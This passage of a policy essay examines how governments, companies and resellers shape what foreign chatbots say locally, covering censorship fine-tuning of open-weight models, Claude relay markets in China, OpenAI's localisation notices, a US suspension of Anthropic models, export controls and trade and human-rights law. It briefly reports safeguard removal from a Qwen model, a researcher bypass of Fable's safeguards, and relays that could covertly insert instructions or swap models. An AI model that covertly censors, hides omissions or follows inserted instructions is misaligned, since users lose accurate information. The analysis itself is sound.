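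Researchers disagree on which models need the treatment. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3% of these models' responses, but Rager and colleagues found that the largest of the six refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. The teams used different questions and counted refusals differently. A host could therefore pass one reasonable test and fail another with the same weights.

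### Adding local norms, and removing them

A host can add a narrow prohibition with very few training examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples intended to improve its reasoning, mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science changed little. When every added example used the same refusal, ten were enough to bring the censorship rate to 98.5%. The model also censored other Chinese topics that the training had not targeted. A government could use the same method for questions about its king, with a similar risk that the model would censor related subjects.

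Companies are already adapting Chinese models to other countries' norms. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek-V3. It has location settings for each country and draws on the work of Islamic scholars from the region. When Colville and colleagues asked in English about the two countries' stance on gay rights, the answer emphasised the hardships gay people face. In Malay and Indonesian, the answers urged them to "turn towards Allah" and reform. DeepSeek's staff gave technical help, but Zetrix chose the religious norms.

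Some of NurAI's answers still reflected the Chinese norms of its underlying model. When the testers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced account. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. In Malay, it declined to recommend any programme for preserving Uyghur culture, although Malaysians have protested outside the Chinese embassy in support of the Uyghurs. A local host that adds its own norms to a foreign model can thus also end up with norms it did not choose.

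Other adaptations protect governments. Early in 2025, models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen described reported abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. The developers did not need to persuade OpenAI or Google to produce either result. For governments, this is the strongest practical argument for open-weight models, but it also gives their citizens good reason to worry about such models.

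Anyone else can modify open-weight models just as freely. One developer removed the safeguards from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular small version of Qwen, and disclaimed responsibility for any harm. The result is the second most downloaded model derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Malaysia can fine Zetrix or order changes to NurAI, but it cannot stop someone from downloading DeepSeek-V3 and adapting it without involving the scholars.

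A government cannot regulate private use of small open models, but it can regulate most public services built on the largest ones. A seven-billion-parameter model runs on a good laptop, where no regulator will find it. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, so in practice it runs in data centres.

Some hosts leave their customers to adapt the model. Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, began offering R1 to businesses in January 2025, and the China Media Project found no sign that Nvidia had retrained it. Nvidia's policy described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility", with developers adapting the model to their own use. If a law does not say whether the host or the developer must test the model, each can reasonably expect the other to do it.

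### China and the resale of Claude and ChatGPT

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, but other companies can resell access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and the Chinese authorities block them. Resellers provide access through relay servers. They open accounts abroad, and the relay forwards Chinese customers' questions to OpenAI or Anthropic as if they were the reseller's own. The provider sees the relay's location instead of the customer's, so it may apply the wrong country's settings. No Chinese filter checks the answer unless the reseller adds one.

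On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay platforms, citing the risk of leaks and illicit trade in data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The concern is technically sound, because a relay can read and keep everything that passes through it. The warning was about security, but the trade also undermines China's control of content. A reseller in Beijing needs permission under the 2023 measures, just as a developer does.

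Anthropic also wanted to stop the trade. In July, Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that the company had increased its efforts to detect indirect access. Earlier reports had named ByteDance and Ant Group among the Chinese companies that avoided its restrictions by using foreign subsidiaries and cloud services.

The trade continued even though both the government and the provider opposed it. In September, *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) put the number of servers at 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary, so the true scale is uncertain. *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) described rapid growth in October. Without a comparable count from before June, nobody can tell whether the ministry's warning slowed the growth.

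Local intermediaries give a state control over a foreign model when they are large, few and dependent on its permission, but very little control when anyone can become one. Resellers in China were not especially hard to find. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar services, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. But a reseller needs only a server, some accounts and a way to take payment, so if shut down it can start again under another name within days. A Canadian cable company could not do that with its network and licence, and Alibaba and Douyin, the partners of Apple and Mercedes-Benz, have far too much to lose in China to try.

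Resale also complicates testing. A relay could substitute a cheaper model for Claude without telling its customers, or insert its own instructions ahead of their prompts. A regulator that finds a forbidden answer in a reseller's app would have to find out which company's model produced it before penalising anyone other than the reseller.

### What local control costs

Open weights are usually free to download, but running them costs money. In early 2025 Nvidia offered R1 with software that cost businesses $4,500 per processor per year, or $36,000 for a server with eight processors. Suppose the processors rent for $2 an hour each, which adds about $140,000 a year, and a closed service charges one cent per answer. The local server then becomes cheaper above roughly 17.6 million answers a year, or 48,000 a day. A large bank might reach that number, but a small country's education ministry probably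 would not.

The closed service will usually do difficult work better, because its developer does not release the weights of its strongest models. For a narrow task, such as answering questions about school enrolment, the difference may not matter. The quality of the local adaptation matters more, and funding does not guarantee it. The Japanese company Abeja received 100 million yen (about $647,000) in government grants to develop new models, and built on Qwen. When Colville and colleagues asked Abeja's model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer said the model was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

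The host also has to do the testing that a closed provider would do, and repeat it whenever it retrains, compresses or replaces the model. But the weights change only when the host changes them, unlike those behind Meta AI in Brazil. A court that had tested a local host's copy could check that the host was still running the same file.

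## Local requirements that developers, home governments and treaties resist

A country that wants the strongest closed models has to ask their developers to adapt them. OpenAI's policy, published on 6 February 2026, allows localisation to change ChatGPT's tone but not the balance of the facts. When a law forces ChatGPT to leave out material, the answer must include a notice identifying the kind of material omitted. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

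These commitments are hard to reconcile. An account of a king's reign that leaves out a corruption scandal is less balanced than one that includes it, even if a notice discloses the omission. In effect, OpenAI will accept a legally required omission but won't hide it. That is awkward for a government that wants deference, because readers who see a notice that information on the king's finances is missing will know what to look up elsewhere. Such a government might ban the notice too, and OpenAI's policy does not cover that case.

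The notice is also easier to provide with a filter than with training, because software that removes a passage can insert a notice in its place. A model trained to leave out a subject writes an answer with no visible gap, so OpenAI would also have to train it to disclose the omission.

Brazil's ban on recommending candidates fits the policy much better, because ChatGPT can decline to recommend a candidate and still give the voter every relevant fact.

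### The UAE version of ChatGPT

The reported version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates is a harder case. One source said it should follow the monarchy's political line. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, first reported the story on the day OpenAI published its policy. OpenAI officials told him that the version was for the country's government and that the public would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

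G42, OpenAI's partner, has close ties to the monarchy, because its chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought shares in OpenAI a few months earlier.

A chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would not necessarily break OpenAI's policy. The promise about facts, the one that matters most for deference norms, covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply to the product Albergotti described. A shorter list of red lines covers every use of OpenAI's models and rules out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. A chatbot that gave civil servants a flattering account of Emirati foreign policy would probably cross none of them.

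There is no public sign that OpenAI has released such a version. On 2 November 2026 it signed more practical deals in Abu Dhabi, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's regulations, starting with food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. A political line hardly matters when checking whether a food shipment has the right certificate. Essaid (2026) reported in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior official dated the partnership to early 2026.

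Another of the November agreements could matter more. Under it, Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. If Inception42 builds its own products on those models, its system prompts can override the default of objectivity. It could build a school assistant that avoids criticising the ruling families, with no promise that pupils would be told, while ChatGPT itself stayed the same.

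### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave, has no comparable procedure for national laws. Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects by default, though deployers can adjust this within limits. Whatever a deployer instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not explain why. A Thai user would learn that Claude would not discuss a subject, but not necessarily that Thai law was the reason. Claude should also not help suppress or persecute dissidents and journalists, which limits what a government could ask for.

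Google has the longest record of adapting products to local law. Google Maps shows some disputed borders differently depending on the user's country, and the company publishes counts of government requests to remove content. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google calls for balance on political subjects but does not appear to promise a notice when local law has changed an answer. Google's record suggests that it will comply with narrow, well-defined demands, such as where to draw a border on a map, but the record is less useful for predicting how Gemini would describe a monarch.

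All these documents are company policies, which the companies can rewrite. A government that dislikes one can wait for a new version or offer the company a better deal, and users have no obvious way to enforce the promises companies make to them.

### American opposition to foreign content rules

The provider's own government may object to local requirements even when the provider is willing to meet them. OpenAI's programme for adapting its technology to other countries works "in coordination with the U.S. government", according to *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company's description of the programme's first partnership. Under President Trump, the US government has also opposed foreign rules on what American platforms may carry.

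In February 2025 Trump told officials to examine whether European and British rules pushed American companies to restrict speech, and to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines. In May the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials it held responsible for censoring Americans. In December it imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

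The United States treated Brazil most harshly. In July 2025 it revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X, imposed financial sanctions on him and raised the tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50%. The tariff order cited both Brazil's demands on American platforms and its prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, Trump's ally, so content rules were only part of the dispute. The US government exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the tariff in November and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs.

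None of this stopped Brazil's electoral court from banning chatbot recommendations a month later, or OpenAI from filing a compliance plan. But Brazil is a large economy that sells much of its output to China. A country whose factories depend on American buyers might drop a chatbot rule after one phone call, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

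Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

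The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

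The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Mythos returned more slowly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the government had approved it for some American organisations on 26 June, and that in September its successor was still open only to vetted partners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW.

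The US government took less than three weeks to get a model's behaviour changed for users everywhere. A programmer in Jakarta now gets more refusals because of a dispute between an American company and its government. In its first four months, by contrast, Brazil's ban had no visible effect on how often chatbots ranked candidates. The US government's task was easier because the filter addressed one narrow technique, but the main difference was that Anthropic could not leave the United States.

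The order's legal basis was doubtful. It treated online access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely, with no transfer of the technology itself, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

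Close relations with Washington did not protect other countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The British prime minister was reportedly lobbying for an exemption within two days (techieray, 2026, *Ctrl+AI+Reg*).

### China's controls on exporting models

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reported that the talks covered both open-weight and closed models. Two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

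China's 16 October draft was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data. But foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt.

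| | American order on Fable and Mythos | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Two named models from one company | 23 AI technologies |
| Using a model online from abroad | Needed a licence | Allowed |
| Running a model on servers abroad | Needed a licence | Controlled if the model contains listed technology |
| Open-weight releases | Not affected, as both models were closed | Automatic licence proposed |
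| Status | In force 12–30 June 2026 | Open for comment until 15 November 2026 |

Companies already had to register some transfers while the rules were in draft. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered transfers and could release and license their models abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so the approval concerned the transfer of the model itself.

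The Chinese draft protects access through services like DeepSeek's website, where users get whatever filters DeepSeek applies. For a country that wants its own behavioural rules, this is less useful than access to the weights, which a local host can alter. The draft would let Beijing decide which future models a local host may have. The automatic licence makes this a small obstacle for now, and Malaysia's NurAI can keep the DeepSeek-V3 weights it already runs.

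Hosting a large model also takes advanced chips, and the United States controls the supply of most of them. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the official reason as the risk that the chips might be diverted to China. The rule has no stated connection with content, but each of these governments now needs American approval for much of the hardware that would make it less dependent on American services.

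### How a threat of withdrawal changes the bargain

The provider's home government can weaken a local rule by punishing the company for complying with it or the country for enforcing it.

Suppose that refusing a small country's rule would cost a provider $2.8 million and complying would cost $1 million (these figures and those below are invented). The provider would comply, but a home-government penalty of just over $1.8 million for giving in to foreign censorship would reverse its decision. In a large country, where refusing might cost $100 million, the penalty would have to be far larger.

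The importing country has to weigh its rule against the service it could lose. It should enforce the rule if:

B > wW

Here B is the rule's value to the country, W is the harm from losing the service, and w is how much enforcing the rule raises the chance of losing it. If B is 10 and W is 100, a government should back down once enforcement adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk. As schools, hospitals and offices come to depend on a chatbot, W rises, and the government should accept less risk of losing it to control how it talks about an election.

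A good substitute lets the government accept more risk. If another provider or a local open-weight model could replace four-fifths of the lost value, W would fall to 20 and the government could accept up to 50 points of added risk. Most of the protection comes from having the alternative ready. A ministry that has already tested its forms and software with a second model can switch within days, while one that starts looking after a suspension may need months.

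The June suspension was a poor threat in one respect, because no foreign government could have avoided it by changing its laws. If the United States may cut off an ally for reasons unrelated to the ally's conduct, the ally gains little safety by abandoning its election rules and has more reason to look for other suppliers. But the suspension showed that the United States can switch off a leading model abroad within hours, and a future administration could attach conditions to continued access.

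### Trade commitments and public morals

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services, the GATS, limits what a country may demand of foreign services in sectors that it has promised to open. Governments wrote most of those promises in the 1990s, before chatbots existed, so a dispute would begin with whether a chatbot counts as a computer service, an information service or a service that no promise covers. If a promise applies, the country may not set quotas on foreign suppliers or treat them worse than its own, except where it wrote such limits into the promise. A behavioural rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign chatbots is therefore fairly safe from challenge, while blocking a foreign chatbot is more exposed to one.

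The best guide is Antigua and Barbuda's case against the United States over online gambling. American law prohibited remote betting services that Antiguan companies were selling to Americans. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, held that the United States had unintentionally opened this sector to foreign suppliers, and that a total ban amounted to a quota of zero.

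The United States relied on an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The exception covers a society's own standards of right and wrong, and the Appellate Body accepted that the gambling laws protected them. The defence still failed because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it applied the ban even-handedly. A government that stopped ChatGPT from recommending candidates but let a domestic chatbot do so would have the same problem.

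In 2009 the United States won a World Trade Organization case against China, which allowed only state-owned companies to import books, films and recordings. China argued that these companies had to check the content to protect public morals. The United States did not dispute China's right to censor, only its claim that censorship required state-owned importers. The Appellate Body agreed that the Chinese government could review the material itself, which would restrict trade less. By the same reasoning, a government can more easily defend requiring foreign models to pass a content test than requiring them to enter through a chosen local partner.

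The Appellate Body also held that China's commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, although China said it had meant only physical products. Old commitments can therefore apply to new technology, so it is risky for a government to assume that none of its commitments covers chatbots.

Trade law does little to distinguish election rules from deference norms. The public order exception protects fundamental interests of society, and fair elections are plainly one of them. But a government could also describe respect for its king or religion as part of public morals, which WTO panels have generally let countries define for themselves. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was necessary and applied equally.

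Some newer trade agreements limit inspection. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members to demand a company's source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. A regulator may still ask for them in a specific investigation. Nobody has settled whether a model's weights count as source code, but tests that only ask the model questions and examine its answers require neither.

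Winning a trade case may achieve little for a small country. After losing to Antigua, the United States moved to withdraw its promise on gambling. Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by only $21 million a year, through suspending American copyrights and other intellectual property rights. It does not appear to have done so. A country that loses before a panel can also often stall the case by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The trade agreements are more useful as arguments in negotiations than as protection against a determined large power.

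### The right to receive information from abroad

Human rights law distinguishes the two kinds of norm much more clearly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". Chatbot users hold this right, so it does not depend on whether a model can have rights or whether a foreign company may invoke them.

The European Convention on Human Rights contains similar words. In 1990 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the Convention by refusing to let a company receive Soviet television by satellite dish. In 2008 it ruled against Sweden because the Swedish courts had let a landlord evict a family over a dish they used to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi. The family could have got news about Iraq elsewhere, but the judges recognised that they also wanted the culture and entertainment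 of their home country. A government that blocks a chatbot therefore can't defend itself merely by pointing out that others remain available.

States may still restrict speech if a law says so clearly and the restriction is necessary for a recognised purpose, such as protecting other people's rights, public order or public morals. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, accepted that a country might restrict opinion polls just before a vote to protect the integrity of the election. It was concerned, however, about states that blocked sources of political commentary during a campaign. A short, narrow ban on recommendations resembles the restriction on polls, while shutting down a chatbot for the whole campaign resembles blocking commentary.

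The committee was much stricter about laws that require deference. It held that heads of state may legitimately be criticised, and expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs and showing disrespect for authority or flags. It considered blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant except where they prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a man's rights by convicting him of insulting President Erdoğan in two Facebook posts, and told Turkey to bring its law into line. Four years later Turkey issued an order against insults by Grok, which suggests that such judgments may change little in practice.

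Many of the governments most interested in deference have not accepted the Covenant. Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have never joined it, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. But Thailand, Turkey, Indonesia, India and Brazil are parties. The committee cannot enforce its views, so they may mainly affect companies, which can cite them as a reason to refuse.

### Whether a country is entitled to set the rules

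Treaties leave open whether a government has a good moral claim to control how a foreign chatbot behaves. The case in favour can be put in a few steps:

1. A people may govern the services offered to its public.
2. Chatbots are services of this kind.
3. Foreign origin does not exempt a service.
4. Therefore a people may set rules for how foreign chatbots behave towards its public.

A liberal critic will object to the first premise, arguing that adults should choose what they read and that calling information a service gives the state no authority over it. Defenders can answer that the rule restrains a company and leaves people free to find the same opinions elsewhere. Britain, for example, requires broadcasters to be impartial but lets newspapers campaign openly for parties. This defence works only if other sources exist. In a country that already censors its press, a rule for chatbots may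 remove the last convenient source of criticism.

Critics can also point out that a government is not the same as its people, and that the UAE's rulers are not elected. Yet few would deny an unelected government the right to ban contaminated food, because residents need that protection whoever governs them. The same reasoning supports rules against sexual images of children, which also protect residents directly, but not rules that mainly benefit the ruler.

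One objection to the second premise is that a chatbot's reply is closer to a private conversation than to a broadcast. But the law also regulates doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, who give advice in private. Those rules mostly require competence and loyalty to the client, and do not tell the adviser which opinions to hold. A rule on election advice can be defended similarly, because voters cannot see why a chatbot leans towards one party, whereas readers usually know their newspaper's politics. This justifies some regulation but does not show that a complete ban is best. A requirement to publish test results, or to explain each match between a voter and a party, might protect voters and still let them have the advice.

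Developers may reject the third premise because neither they nor their other users had a say in the local law. Car makers have no vote in most of the countries whose safety standards they follow, but nobody thinks this exempts their cars from those standards. The analogy fails if one country's rule changes the AI model for everyone, so a government's claim is strongest when it asks only for a local version of the model. The United States accepts the premise when it is the importer. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, partly out of fear that China could manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to users' data.

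A country that relies on this argument must hold its own companies to the same rules and accept that other countries may regulate its exports. It must also accept that the provider's home state has its own interests, including a real one in keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile armies. That interest could justify withholding a hacking tool, but it would not justify stopping Brazil from asking that a chatbot stay neutral between candidates.

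The first premise appeals to a people's right to govern itself, which supports fair election rules but counts against rules of deference that hide a ruler's failures. People need information about their rulers to exercise that right. A fair election rule helps them choose a government without hidden pressure, whereas hiding a ruler's failures withholds information they need to decide whether the ruler should stay.

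A defender of Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy could reply that many Thais sincerely revere the king, and that he is a constitutional monarch who does not run the government, so requiring respectful language would deprive voters of very little. This argument has some force if the rule covers only insults and tone, but much less if it covers facts, because the crown's wealth and political influence are matters of public interest. Nobody can measure how many Thais support the rule while each offence carries up to 15 years in prison, because the people most likely to oppose it have good reason to stay silent.

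Rules about religion fall between the two. They can protect ordinary believers, including minorities, from abuse, and a model required to discuss a faith courteously can still present any argument about it. But a ban on explaining why some people doubt or leave the faith denies those citizens information they have a claim to, even if a majority votes for the ban.

An election rule can fail the same standard. A governing party could write one that stopped chatbots from mentioning its leader's criminal conviction, and call this neutrality. An independent court issued the Brazilian ban, but the ban doesn't define "disfavour", which leaves room for that kind of abuse. An acceptable election rule would apply equally to the government and its opponents and leave accurate information available. Citizens must also be able to find out that the rule exists, or they can't argue for its repeal. A chatbot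 can easily tell a voter that Brazilian law stops it from recommending a candidate. A government that wants a model to omit a ruler's failures will usually want to hide the omission too, so it would find OpenAI's promised notice harder to accept than Brazil would.
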